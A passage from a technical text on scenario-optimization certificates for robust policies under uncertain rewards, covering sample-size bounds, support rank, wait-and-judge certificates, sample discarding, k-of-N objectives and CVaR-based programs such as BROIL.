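To apply the theorem to a policy, one has to count d. The program's variables are the occupancy measure u and the level t. With |S| states and |A| actions, u has |S||A| entries, but the flow constraints tie them together with |S| independent equations. Adding one for t gives

d = |S|(|A| − 1) + 1.

For 100 states and 4 actions, d = 301, and certifying the policy at ε = β = 0.05 takes about 6,590 samples. A linear program can handle that many, but the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states, so a problem with a million states would need tens of millions.

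When rewards are linear in q features, the count is usually much smaller. The sampled constraint μᵀwᵢ ≥ t then depends on the policy only through its feature expectations μ. The feature expectations that some policy can achieve form a convex set, because U is convex and μ is linear in u. One can therefore restate the whole program as a search over μ and t, which has

d = q + 1

variables. With 9 features, d = 10, and the count falls from about 6,590 to 311. It stays at 311 if the same nine features describe a million states, although the linear program itself becomes much larger.

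More generally, d in the theorem can be replaced by the support rank, which is the number of decision variables minus the dimension of the largest subspace that the sampled constraints never restrict. *On the probabilistic feasibility of solutions in multi-agent optimization problems under uncertainty* (2020) applies this result to a group of agents whose uncertain constraint depends only on an n-dimensional aggregate of their decisions. The support rank is then at most n + 1, however many agents there are.

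Features whose weights are known do not count toward the support rank, because their contribution to the return is the same under every sample. Each constraint therefore depends only on t minus that contribution and on the expectations of the uncertain features. If four of the nine weights are known, d = 6 and the guarantee requires 208 samples. If the reward can be any function of the state, there is one feature for each of the 100 states. The discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which removes one degree of freedom, so d = 100 and the guarantee requires about 2,330 samples.

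Even the support rank can overstate how many samples matter. *On the Sample Size of Random Convex Programs with Structured Dependence* (Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the support rank equals the number of variables, although there is almost surely only one support constraint. The earlier choice between routes L and R has the same structure. It has two variables, the probability of taking R and the level t, but the sample with the highest penalty gives the lowest return for every policy. No other sample can be a support constraint, so 59 samples are enough at ε = β = 0.05, rather than 93. In larger problems, it may be impossible to spot such structure in advance, but the samples that matter can be counted after solving, and that count can support a stronger certificate.

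Considering only deterministic policies can also reduce the number of samples required. The example with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ such policies, and the union bound over them requires 2,762 samples, fewer than half of the 6,590. However, the search is then no longer a linear program, and the best deterministic policy may have a lower worst-case return than a randomized one. With nine features, the scenario count is far smaller than either number.

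None of these counts depends on the distribution of the reward, or on the number of uncertain parameters except through d. Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, stresses that the user only needs samples from the distribution and does not have to know it. The theorem therefore covers the multimodal posteriors of inverse reinforcement learning. Calafiore also extends the theory to programs that can be infeasible. These can have d + 1 support constraints, which adds one term to the binomial sum. The reward program does not require that term, because every policy satisfies the sampled constraints once t is low enough.

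### Breaking ties

The proofs assume that each sampled program has a single solution, but reward programs often have many. Suppose one sampled reward gives return 1 under every policy. Then t cannot exceed 1, and every policy with a return of at least 1 under the other samples is optimal. Some of these policies may do badly under a large fraction of the reward distribution, but not under any of the sampled rewards. Choosing freely among them after seeing the samples would bring back the selection problem of the 1,000 routes.

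The remedy is to fix, before sampling, a rule for choosing among optimal solutions. Campi and Garatti take the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Calafiore and Campi allow any fixed list of convex functions, which are minimized in turn until a single solution remains. For rewards, a sensible first choice is the negative of the mean return, which selects the policy with the highest mean return among those that share the best worst case. The mean has to come from the distribution itself or from separate draws, since a function that changes with the sampled rewards is not a fixed rule. Accepting whichever solution the solver returns is also risky unless the solver implements such a rule.

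Occupancy measures with the same feature expectations μ have the same violation probability, so the tie-breaking rule only has to select a unique μ.

### What the certificate covers

With enough samples, the program's policy u and level t satisfy P(uᵀR ≥ t) ≥ 1 − ε with confidence 1 − β, so t is a lower bound on the ε-percentile of the policy's return. The probability is over the distribution that supplied the samples, and whether it is informative about the true reward depends on where that distribution came from. Like the percentile criterion, the certificate does not limit how far the return can fall below t in the remaining cases.

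The confidence level 1 − β applies to a single run with N chosen in advance. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* treats each run as an independent trial that yields a valid solution with probability at least 1 − β. A designer who runs the program ten times at β = 0.05 therefore has up to a 40% chance that at least one certificate is wrong. Keeping the run with the highest t favours samples that missed the bad rewards. Dividing β by the number of runs corrects for this and requires few extra samples, because the required N grows only logarithmically in 1/β.

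The certificate applies only to the policy that the program returned, not to a version adjusted afterwards, even slightly. The adjusted policy can still be certified with fresh draws of the reward function, because it is fixed before they are taken. At ε = β = 0.05, 59 fresh draws are enough.

### How far the policy is from the best one

Let v(ε) be the optimal value of the percentile criterion. A valid t cannot exceed v(ε), but the certificate does not bound how far t can fall below it.

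Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, use an example with a single variable to show how far a certified level can fall below the best one. Restated in terms of returns, the example has one policy whose return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.2. The best level is 0.2, since the return falls below it with probability 0.2. Fifteen samples certify the lowest sampled return with about 96% confidence, but that return is only 0.06 on average. The method needs enough margin for an unlucky sample to still give a valid level, so a typical sample gives a level far below the optimum.

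One way to measure the gap is to compare t with the percentile optimum at a stricter tolerance ε′. The policy that achieves v(ε′) has at least a (1 − ε′)ᴺ chance of reaching that level under all N samples, and when it does, t is at least v(ε′). Calafiore uses this kind of comparison to place the sampled optimum between the optima of two chance-constrained problems. With 9 features and 311 samples, the bounds t ≤ v(0.05) and t ≥ v(0.00016) each hold with 95% confidence. The second tolerance is about 300 times stricter. The two levels may still be close if returns have thin tails, but they can be very far apart when there is a 3% chance of lava.

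Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, bound the gap in units of return. Let h(ε) be the largest distance, over all policies, between a policy's worst possible return and its ε-percentile. No policy's ε-percentile can exceed the full worst-case optimum v(0) by more than h(ε), and t is never below v(0), so

v(ε) − t ≤ h(ε).

In general convex programs, another constant multiplies h(ε). In max-min problems this constant is 1, because relaxing every return constraint by some amount raises the optimal t by the same amount.

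The bound is informative only when h(ε) is small. For Gaussian rewards, the bound is infinite. With bounded rewards, it deteriorates quickly as the number of uncertain weights grows, because the worst combinations of many weights are very improbable. For example, suppose nine weights are independent and uniform on the same interval. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues' method then gives an h(0.05) of 0.05^(1/9), or 72%, of the widest range of returns that any policy has, compared with 5% for a single weight.

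With confidence 1 − β, t exceeds the full worst case v(0) by at most the same quantity, h(ε). *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) notes that a bound on V alone does not bound the optimal value of the robust problem, so some such condition on the distribution is unavoidable. Calafiore and Campi's 2005 paper gives an extreme example, a cost-minimization problem in which one event with probability one in a million raises the optimal cost from 0 to 1,000,000. A sample of a few hundred will almost certainly miss that event, although the certificate at ε = 0.05 is still correct.

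Drawing more samples doesn't close the gap between t and v(ε). Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that, for a fixed ε, a larger N improves only the confidence and tends to lower t. A designer who wants the least cautious certified policy should therefore use the smallest N that the theorem allows. To get arbitrarily close to v(ε), the designer needs a large sample and must choose optimally which rewards to discard. That choice is the same combinatorial problem that makes the percentile criterion hard.

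## Certificates computed after the policy is found

### Why counting variables fails for large policies

The number of sampled rewards that the 2008 theorem requires grows with the number of decision variables d, which makes it impractical for neural-network policies. At ε = 0.05, a network with a million parameters would need over 20 million sampled rewards. The theorem also requires convexity, and a network's return is not a concave function of its parameters. Without convexity, d does not limit the number of support constraints. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) illustrates this with a small non-convex program in which all six constraints are support constraints, because removing any one of them allows a better solution.

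The wait-and-judge approach, which Campi and Garatti introduced in 2018, instead computes the bound after the program is solved. It uses the complexity s, the size of the smallest set of samples that reproduces the solution. This size varies from one draw of the N samples to the next, and it can be small even when d is very large. The user fixes a function ε(·) before sampling, solves the program, finds s, and reports ε(s) as the bound on the violation probability V. The guarantee is P(V > ε(s)) ≤ β.

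Wait-and-judge assumed that exactly one irreducible set of samples reproduces the solution, which is a mild condition for convex problems and a severe one otherwise. Campi and colleagues removed it in the same year, along with convexity. Their proof extends the union bound behind the 2006 result from sets of d samples to sets of every size k below N. It shows that any function with ε(N) = 1 and

Σₖ₌₀^(N−1) C(N, k) (1 − ε(k))^(N−k) = β

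is valid. With 1,000 samples, β = 10⁻⁶ and β divided evenly among the terms, a complexity of 6 certifies a violation probability of at most 5.4%, and a complexity of 11 certifies 7.7%.

### The current certificate

*Non-convex scenario optimization* (2025) showed that the main wait-and-judge results also hold without convexity. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, state the resulting certificate for their software toolbox. It is ε(s) = 1 − t(s) for s < N, and ε(N) = 1, where t(s) is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

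(β/N) Σᵢ₌ₛ^(N−1) C(i, s) tⁱ⁻ˢ − C(N, s) tᴺ⁻ˢ = 0.

(This t has nothing to do with the promised return t.) The polynomial is easier to interpret in terms of ε = 1 − t. Let B be the number of N draws that land in a set of probability ε. Multiplying the equation by Nε^(s+1) turns it into

Nε · P(B = s) = β · P(B > s).

At the solution, P(B > s) is usually close to 1, so ε(s) is roughly the value at which the chance of exactly s hits falls to β/(Nε). For 1,000 samples, β = 10⁻⁶ and s = 6, this gives an ε(s) of 3.1% instead of 5.4%.

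Consider again the reward program with nine features, where d = 10 and 311 samples guarantee ε = 0.05 at β = 0.05. After solving it, the certificate depends on how many of the 311 samples determine the policy:

| Complexity s | Certified violation ε(s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 6 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 6.9% |

With s = 4, the certificate is tighter than the 5% bound the theorem gives in advance. Above s = 6 it is looser, because the formula allows for every complexity up to 311 and does not use the fact that s cannot exceed 10. Anyone who wants to report the smaller of the two bounds has to split β between them.

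The gain is much larger when d is large and s is small. One of Wooding and colleagues' benchmarks is a robot-navigation problem with 118 decision variables and 500 samples, only one of which determines the solution. At β = 10⁻⁶, they certify a violation probability of at most 4.0%. The 2008 theorem, which counts all 118 variables, would give a bound of about 33%.

### Consistency and non-degeneracy

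These certificates apply to consistent procedures. A procedure is consistent if its solution does not depend on the order of the samples, satisfies every sampled constraint, and stays the same when a sample it already satisfies is added. An exact solver with a fixed tie-breaking rule meets all three conditions. It meets the third because a new constraint that the old optimum satisfies can only rule out alternatives, so the old optimum remains the best.

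A network trained by gradient descent usually fails the last condition. Adding a sampled reward changes the gradients, and therefore the final parameters, even if the old network already did well under that reward. Removing any sample also changes the network, so the complexity is N and the certificate is ε(N) = 1. Replacing d with s avoids counting parameters, but it helps only if training produces exactly the same policy when most of the samples are left out.

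It may be possible to build such a procedure around an ordinary training algorithm. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) uses the size of a compressed subset of the data to bound the probability that a new observation changes that subset. *Learning by Compression* (2026) describes earlier work on a meta-algorithm that turns any learning algorithm into a suitable compression scheme. For rewards, one could train on a few samples, add the remaining sample under which the policy falls furthest below a target return, retrain from the same random seed, and repeat until the policy reaches the target under all the rest. Only the rewards used in training would then count towards s. The repeated training runs would take considerable compute for a large model.

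Non-degeneracy is a separate condition, which requires that, with probability one, only one irreducible list of samples reproduces the solution. The upper bound does not need this condition, but Wooding and colleagues also give a lower limit on V, which is unreliable without it. With a finite list of reward hypotheses, for example, V falls to zero once every hypothesis has appeared in the sample. Reproducing the policy may still require several samples, so s stays positive, and a positive lower limit would be wrong. In practice the lower limit is often zero, as in an inventory benchmark with 500 samples and s = 7, where the limits are 0 and 6.7%. It is positive in a power-dispatch benchmark with 150 samples and s = 34, where the limits are 7.9% and 45%.

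As Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, points out, nobody can check non-degeneracy when the distribution is unknown, and it fails for distributions that put positive probability on single points. Berger's own bound avoids it for problems in which s never exceeds a known number d, convex or not:

P(V > ε) ≤ C(N, d) · min over m from d to N of (1 − ε)^(N−m) / C(m, d).

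To see why, fix d of the N samples and ask how likely they are to determine the solution while V exceeds ε. Take any m samples that include these d. The d must also determine the solution for the m samples alone, which by symmetry has probability 1/C(m, d), and the other N − m samples must then fail to expose that solution. There are C(N, d) ways to choose the d samples. Setting m = d recovers the oldest bound of this type, and a larger m usually gives a much better one. For N = 500, d = 10 and β = 0.05, the formulas that Berger compares give:

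| Bound | Needs convexity or non-degeneracy | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound (m = d) | No | 9.7% |
| Wait-and-judge certificate with s = d | No | 4.3% |
| Berger | No | 3.9% |
| Binomial sum of the 2008 theorem | Yes | 3.1% |

So dropping both assumptions now weakens the guarantee by less than one percentage point. The remaining difficulty in non-convex problems is knowing a useful d or finding s.

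### Finding the samples that determine the solution

Campi and colleagues describe a simple search that removes each sample in turn and solves the problem again. If the solution is unchanged, the search discards the sample permanently; otherwise it puts the sample back. This takes N further solves, and for optimization problems it ends with a list from which no sample can be removed without changing the solution. A different order might have led to a shorter list, but an overly long list only weakens the certificate, because ε(s) grows with the list's length s. Missing a sample that matters is an error, because the reported bound is then too small.

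For linear programs, Wooding and colleagues' toolbox shortens the one-at-a-time search by using the dual value that the solver returns for each sampled constraint. Only samples with nonzero dual values are candidates. In the reward program, these are the samples with positive weight in the least favourable weighted average. The toolbox checks that the candidates alone reproduce the optimum, then runs the search on them. This takes a handful of solves instead of hundreds.

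In non-convex problems, a sample can affect the solution even if its constraint is slack there. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two routes without randomizing. Route A has returns 5 and 6 under two sampled rewards, and route B has returns 9 and 2. The agent picks A, with t = 5, so only the first sample is active. Without the second sample, it would pick B, with t = 9. If the agent may randomize, the problem is convex again. The agent then takes A with probability 7/8, and both samples are active because the expected return is 5.5 under each. With deterministic policies or neural networks, counting the active samples can therefore underestimate s.

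The full search can be very slow when each solve is hard. In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) scheduled four power generators to meet Spain's electricity demand over a day. The problem has 480 variables, 384 of them binary, and the one-at-a-time search took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average to compute the bound. They also found a slightly looser bound that takes half a millisecond to compute. Each hour's demand only sets a lower limit on production, so the sampled days with the highest demand in some hour, at most 24 of them, determine every constraint. This method does not apply to uncertain rewards because it requires the uncertainty to enter as a separate additive term, whereas in uᵀr it multiplies the policy.

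### Max-min policies for sampled decision processes

The nearest published application to policies is by Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*. They treat the transition probabilities as uncertain, not the reward. Each policy is judged by its probability of meeting a formal requirement, such as a drone reaching its goal without hitting an obstacle. They draw 200 sets of parameters, each defining a complete Markov decision process, and look for one policy that maximizes the lowest such probability over all 200. A subgradient method repeatedly finds the sample on which the current policy does worst and improves the policy there. They then take the number of active samples as s, compute the upper limit of the two-sided certificate at β = 10⁻⁵, and estimate the true violation probability from fresh parameter draws.

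| Benchmark | State-action pairs | Certified violation | Observed violation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol (2, 2) | 306 | 18.7% | 0.9% | 4 seconds |
| Consensus protocol (2, 32) | 5,586 | 51.6% | 0.2% | 3 minutes |
| Drone, "uniform" | 45,852 | 24.5% | 7.7% | 24 hours |
| Drone, "y-pos" | 45,852 | 16.3% | 9.5% | 26 hours |

The certified values do not grow with the number of state-action pairs. By the formula, 18.7% corresponds to 12 active samples out of 200, and 24.5% corresponds to 20. No observed violation exceeded its bound, but some bounds give very little information. On another benchmark, a communication protocol with 42,064 state-action pairs, the certified violation was 100%.

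The single robust policy can be compared with two alternatives. The first replaces the 200 samples with an interval for each transition probability, which lets every transition take its worst value at once. In the "uniform" setting, the resulting drone policy has a vacuous certificate and a guaranteed success probability of 6.5%, compared with 19.5% for the subgradient policy. The second, an earlier method, computes a separate policy for each set of parameters. It certifies a violation of only 5.6%, but the user has to know the true parameters when the drone flies. When Rickard and colleagues withheld them, the violation rose to 75%.

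To equate active samples with support samples, Rickard and colleagues assume non-degeneracy, which is hard to defend in general. With uncertain transitions the problem is not convex, so slack samples can affect the solution. Their theorem concerns the exact optimum, but they leave a full convergence analysis of the subgradient method to later work. With known transitions and uncertain rewards, the linear program avoids both problems.

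### What s reveals about one particular policy

The theorem limits how often the whole procedure gives a wrong bound, averaged over all samples and all values of s. It does not imply that, given s = 4, there is a 95% chance that V is at most 3.9% for the policy that was found.

The example with one state, two actions and two mirror-image rewards shows the difference. Suppose both rewards are equally likely and N = 20. If both appear in the sample, the policy randomizes evenly, s = 2, and V = 0. If all 20 draws are the same, the policy always takes one action, s = 1, and V = 50%. With β = 0.05, the certificate for s = 1 is 29%, so it is wrong whenever s = 1. The theorem still holds, because 20 identical draws occur only about twice in a million runs.

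Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, works out what else one needs to know. Let pₙ(k) be the probability that n samples have complexity k. Under regularity conditions that ordinary scenario programs satisfy when the support constraints reproduce the solution,

E[(1 − V)ᴹ | s = k] = (p_(N+M)(k) / p_N(k)) · C(N, k) / C(N+M, k).

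The proof adds M fresh draws to the original N. The old solution satisfies all the fresh draws, and s = k, exactly when the enlarged sample has complexity k and its k determining samples all lie among the original N. By symmetry, if the enlarged sample has complexity k, those k samples all lie among the original N with probability C(N, k)/C(N+M, k). Together, these probabilities for every M determine the whole distribution of V given s = k.

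If pₙ(k) stays the same for all sample sizes from N upwards, the first factor is 1, and V has the beta distribution with mean k/(N + 1). This covers the fully supported programs of the 2008 theorem, where the complexity is always d. When the complexity is random, the beta formula is generally wrong. In one of Calafiore's examples, the program finds the smallest upper limits on two coordinates that cover 20 random points in a square. One point determines both limits with probability 1/20, and otherwise two points do. The average violation is 9.3% in both cases, because the largest values of the two coordinates are independent of whether they belong to the same point. The beta formula would give 4.8% for one point and 9.5% for two.

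A guarantee conditional on s needs information beyond s, either about the structure of the problem or about the probabilities pₙ(k). For any N, any complexity k of at least 1 and any level below 100%, Calafiore constructs a decision rule that sometimes has complexity k and whose violation probability exceeds that level whenever it does. Someone who can draw as many rewards as necessary can estimate the probabilities pₙ(k) by solving the program for many simulated samples of different sizes, but the same draws would be more useful for testing the policy directly.

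### Testing the finished policy on fresh rewards

The policy is fixed after training, so 59 fresh rewards are again enough to certify it at ε = β = 0.05, provided it reaches t under all of them. The test doesn't require convexity, an optimal solution, or a count of parameters or support constraints, and it works however the policy was trained. Its confidence level holds for the particular policy tested, regardless of that policy's complexity. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, prove that finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and compressibility are each sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. A training method may therefore generalize well even where neither theory applies, and a test on fresh rewards can show that it did.

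A few failures are acceptable if the test is large enough. The tester fixes the number M of fresh draws, counts the failures f, and reports the ε at which the chance of f or fewer failures equals β. With 311 fresh draws and β = 0.05, ε is 1.0% for no failures and 2.9% for four. With 59 draws, even a policy with a true violation probability of 2% has only a 30% chance of producing no failures.

One can also use the fresh draws to set a new level for the same policy, instead of testing the t from training. With 311 draws, the tenth lowest return is a valid level at ε = β = 0.05, by the same binomial sum that requires 311 samples for d = 10. The new level is higher than the old t if fewer than ten of the fresh returns fall below t.

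The fresh test takes much less computation than finding s. In the linear reward problem, each draw requires one inner product, μᵀw. For a neural policy, one batch of trajectories or responses can be scored under every fresh reward, but the error from using a finite batch has to be added to the margin. Finding s requires solving the program again, which for a network means retraining it.

The two methods are closer when compared by the number of draws they need, because draws kept for testing cannot also help to choose the policy. Suppose 622 draws are available for the problem with nine features. Using all of them in the program certifies a violation probability of at most 2.0% if s = 4. Using half for training and half for testing certifies 2.9% if four of the 311 tests fail, about the number expected if the policy violates t for 1.3% of rewards. But using all 622 samples in the program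 also makes the policy more cautious and usually lowers t. When the support set is larger, the test gives the tighter of the two bounds. In Rickard and colleagues' first benchmark, 200 further draws with two failures would certify 8.0% at β = 10⁻⁵, compared with 18.7% from the active samples.

Complexity certificates are therefore most useful when the solution is exact, s is small and new draws are hard to obtain, as when each reward hypothesis is a separately trained reward model. When a posterior sampler can easily produce thousands of rewards, there is little reason not to test the policy on fresh draws. Each set of fresh draws is good for only one test, however. If a designer adjusts the policy after seeing failures, those draws become part of the training sample, and the adjusted policy must be tested on new ones.

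## Less pessimistic uses of the same samples

In the sampled program, one bad draw can rule out a good policy, and more draws make this more likely. A designer can avoid this by deleting some of the worst samples, optimizing against several of the worst hypotheses at once, or maximizing the average return over the worst fraction of hypotheses.

### Discarding samples

Deleting the samples that hold t down and solving again raises t. But the deleted rewards were evidence about the distribution, so the bound on the violation probability V must get weaker. In their 2011 paper, Campi and Garatti work out by how much. Suppose a designer removes r of the N samples by any rule, and the final policy falls short of t under all r of them. For a convex program with d variables,

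P(V > ε) ≤ C(r + d − 1, r) · Σᵢ₌₀^(r+d−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i).

With r = 0, this is the 2008 theorem. To derive the general formula for a fully supported problem, fix which r samples to remove, and let α be the violation probability of the solution to the other N − r. Then α has the beta distribution from the 2008 theorem. Given α, the solution falls short under all r removed samples with probability αʳ. Integrating αʳ against the beta distribution over α > ε, and multiplying by the C(N, r) ways to choose the removed samples, gives the right-hand side.

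The factor C(r + d − 1, r) is the average number of ways to remove r samples so that the resulting solution violates all of them. For d = 10 and r = 10, this average is 92,378. A removal rule picks one of these ways, but the formula has to hold even for a rule that always picks the one whose solution has the highest V.

Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, eliminate the factor by specifying the rule for removing samples. They solve the program, remove its support constraints, and repeat these steps until they have removed r samples. If a stage has fewer than d support constraints, they remove additional samples in an order fixed beforehand, so that each batch contains exactly d. The bound is then the binomial sum alone. It requires non-degeneracy, but the final policy no longer has to violate every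 removed sample. The bound holds with equality for some problems, such as finding the shortest interval that contains a set of random points.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) extends the leave-one-out argument behind E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1) to procedures that remove r samples. A new reward can cause a violation only if the procedure, run on all N + 1 rewards, would either remove it or need it to determine the policy. The bound therefore becomes E[V] ≤ (r + d)/(N + 1), so each removed sample adds as much to it as a support constraint does. The argument assumes that deleting any sample that is neither removed nor needed leaves the policy unchanged, which is not true of every removal heuristic.

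For the reward program with nine features, where d = 10, the two bounds allow these removals at ε = β = 0.05:

| Samples N | Removals, 2011 formula | Average V at most | Removals, batches of ten | Average V at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 311 | 0 | 3.2% | 0 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.0% | 20 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 310 | 3.2% | 450 | 4.6% |

The designer tolerates a violation of 5%, so a much lower average means the policy is more cautious than necessary. Under the 2011 formula, 1,000 samples with ten removed typically give a more cautious policy than 311 samples with none removed. Even 10,000 samples only raise the average back to 3.2%. Batch removal does better, but it also needs several thousand samples to make much difference.

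Romao and colleagues compared batch removal with a greedy method on a production-planning problem with ten variables and 2,000 samples, at β = 10⁻⁶. The greedy method relies on the 2011 formula and removes one sample at a time, always the one whose removal helps most. At ε = 0.03, the new bound allowed 18 removals, but working in batches of ten limited batch removal to 10, and the greedy method found a better solution. At ε = 0.08, batch removal found a solution about 4% better than the greedy method's. It also takes much less computation, since removing 100 samples requires 11 solves instead of 1,101.

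Discarding works best when every policy has the same worst samples. This is true in the example with routes L and R, so one can remove samples in order of penalty without paying any extra factor. At ε = 0.15 and β = 0.05, the program with discarding behaves as follows:

| Samples N | Removals allowed | Probability of choosing R |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 25% |
| 200 | 21 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 131 | over 99.9% |

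Without removals, the probability of choosing R had already fallen to 0.5% at 50 samples. With removals, drawing more samples makes the program more likely to choose the route that the percentile criterion selects.

In larger problems, the worst samples depend on the policy, and the choice of which to remove matters. Romao and colleagues note that only one result, also from the 2011 paper, addresses how good the final objective is, and that it requires removing the best possible set of r samples, which is hard to find. Greedy and batch removal keep the guarantee on V but do not guarantee that t is close to the best achievable level.

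### Objectives based on the k worst of N draws

Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, keep all the samples and change the objective. They draw N reward hypotheses at random and average a policy's expected return over the k hypotheses under which it is lowest. The policy's k-of-N score is the expected value of this average over all possible draws.

The score is a weighted average over percentiles of the policy's return. Let η run from 0 for the worst reward hypothesis to 1 for the best. A draw at percentile η is among the k worst if fewer than k of the other N − 1 draws fall below it, so for k < N the weight is

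g(η) = (N/k) · P(fewer than k of N − 1 draws fall below η) = (N/k) · (1 − I_η(k, N − k)),

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function. For k = 1, this simplifies to N(1 − η)ᴺ⁻¹. The 1-of-1 score is the mean return. As N grows with k = 1, the weight moves towards η = 0, and the score approaches the worst case.

If k instead grows in proportion to N, the weight approaches a step function that is constant up to k/N and zero above it, and the score approaches CVaR, the average return over the worst k/N of reward hypotheses. The worst fifth of hypotheses gets 67% of the weight in the 1-of-5 score, 89% in the 10-of-50 score, and about 97.5% in the 200-of-1,000 score.

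To find a policy with the highest score, Chen and Bowling describe the procedure as a game. Chance draws N hypotheses, an adversary selects k of them, and chance picks one of the k. The agent then acts without knowing any of these choices. The adversary's best reply to any policy is to select the k hypotheses under which that policy does worst, so any equilibrium policy for the agent maximizes the k-of-N score.

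The adversary's full strategy would have to specify a choice for each of infinitely many possible samples. Chen and Bowling avoid storing it by using CFR-BR, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization in which the adversary always plays its best response. Each iteration draws N new hypotheses, evaluates the current policy under all of them, and randomly picks one of the k under which the policy does worst. Under that hypothesis, the algorithm computes how much better or worse each action in each state would have been than the current policy, and adds the difference to a running total called the regret. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

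Every iteration uses new draws, so the objective depends on the reward distribution and not on one fixed sample. Suppose again that route R's penalty is exponential with mean 0.87. The 1-of-N objective selects R for every N up to 5 and L for every larger N, while the sampled program with N = 5 selects R in 59% of runs. In a k-of-N objective, N and k set the attitude to risk and the number of iterations determines the accuracy, so running more iterations doesn't make the policy more cautious. If only a fixed list of N hypotheses is available and every iteration uses all of them, the objective becomes the average of the k worst returns on that list.

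Chen and Bowling prove that the number of iterations needed is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. When only rewards are uncertain, it is also polynomial in the number of time steps. With uncertain transitions, past states carry information about the dynamics, so the best policy may depend on the whole history, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. The bound is very loose. For 9 states, 3 actions and 3 steps, it requires about 140 billion iterations to come within 10% of the possible range of returns with 95% confidence. It also covers only how close the score is to the best possible score, and doesn't provide a level t that the return reaches with a stated probability.

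Chen and Bowling's result extends to any objective whose weight on percentile η is sufficiently smooth and never increases with η. This includes close approximations to CVaR. It excludes the percentile criterion, because that puts all its weight on one percentile and none on those below it. Chen and Bowling conjecture that some form of this condition is also necessary for an efficient algorithm.

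They tested the method on a small model of diabetes management. A patient chooses one of three insulin doses at each of three daily meals, and the nine states combine blood glucose level with meal size. Both the rewards and the transition probabilities were uncertain. On over 10,000 sampled models, the 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 policies did better than the 1-of-1 policy at low percentiles and worse at high ones. The 10-of-50 policy did worse than the 1-of-5 policy at the high percentiles but slightly better in the worst 20% of models, so k/N, which is 0.2 for both, does not determine the policy on its own.

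A fourth policy, optimal for the average model, did worse than the 1-of-1 policy at almost every percentile. This was possible only because the transitions were uncertain too. If only the rewards had been uncertain, this policy would have had the highest mean return.

### Conditional value at risk as a linear program

CVaR is convenient to optimize directly because one can write its value at level ε as a maximum:

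CVaR(u) = max over σ of { σ − (1/ε) E[ max(0, σ − uᵀR) ] }.

Raising σ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and to the shortfall under every hypothesis whose return is below σ. The net effect is positive as long as fewer than a fraction ε of hypotheses have returns below σ, so the best σ is the ε-percentile of the return. Substituting that value gives the average return over the worst ε fraction of hypotheses.

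Brown and colleagues use this formula in Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which maximizes a mixture of the mean return and CVaR. Such mixtures are called soft-robust criteria. With N equally likely posterior samples, the program is

maximize λ · (1/N) Σᵢ uᵀrᵢ + (1 − λ) · ( σ − (1/(εN)) Σᵢ zᵢ ) over u, σ and z,

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − uᵀrᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

the flow constraints on u, and u ≥ 0.

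Each zᵢ is the amount by which the return under sample i falls short of σ. Setting λ = 1 maximizes the mean return, and λ = 0 maximizes CVaR alone. If λ = 0 and ε is at most 1/N, the worst ε fraction lies entirely within the worst sample, so the program maximizes the minimum return. With 2,000 samples and ε = 0.05, CVaR is the average return over the worst 100.

*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) proves that the soft-robust score equals the policy's return under the least favourable reweighting of the samples, where each sample's weight must stay between λ/N and λ/N + (1 − λ)/(εN). With λ = 0, ε = 0.05 and 2,000 samples, no sample can have more than 1% of the weight, whereas in the plain minimum one sample can have all of it. The paper studies uncertain transitions, for which optimizing the soft-robust criterion is NP-hard. When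 only the reward is uncertain, the criterion can be optimized with the linear program above.

### Why CVaR is a conservative substitute for the percentile

CVaR, the average of the worst ε fraction of returns, cannot exceed the best return in that fraction, which is the ε-percentile. So a policy whose true CVaR is at least t also satisfies P(uᵀR ≥ t) ≥ 1 − ε. Unlike the percentile, CVaR is a concave function of the occupancy measure, so a linear program over the samples can maximize it without choosing which hypotheses to ignore.

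CVaR is more conservative than the percentile at the same ε, by an amount that depends on the tail of the return distribution. For Gaussian returns at ε = 0.05, CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.64 for the percentile. Raising ε to 0.125 in the Gaussian case gives CVaR about the same margin as the percentile at 0.05.

The difference is larger for route R, which has an exponential penalty. At ε = 0.15, its percentile is 1.35 but its CVaR is only 0.48. Maximizing CVaR therefore selects L, which always returns 1, and selects R only once ε reaches about 0.27. CVaR does, however, depend on how bad the worst cases are. In the lava example at ε = 0.05, the shortcut has a CVaR of −56 and the detour has a CVaR of 6. If the bad outcome is −10,000 instead of −100, the shortcut's CVaR falls to about −6,000.

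### Why the sample estimate is not a certificate

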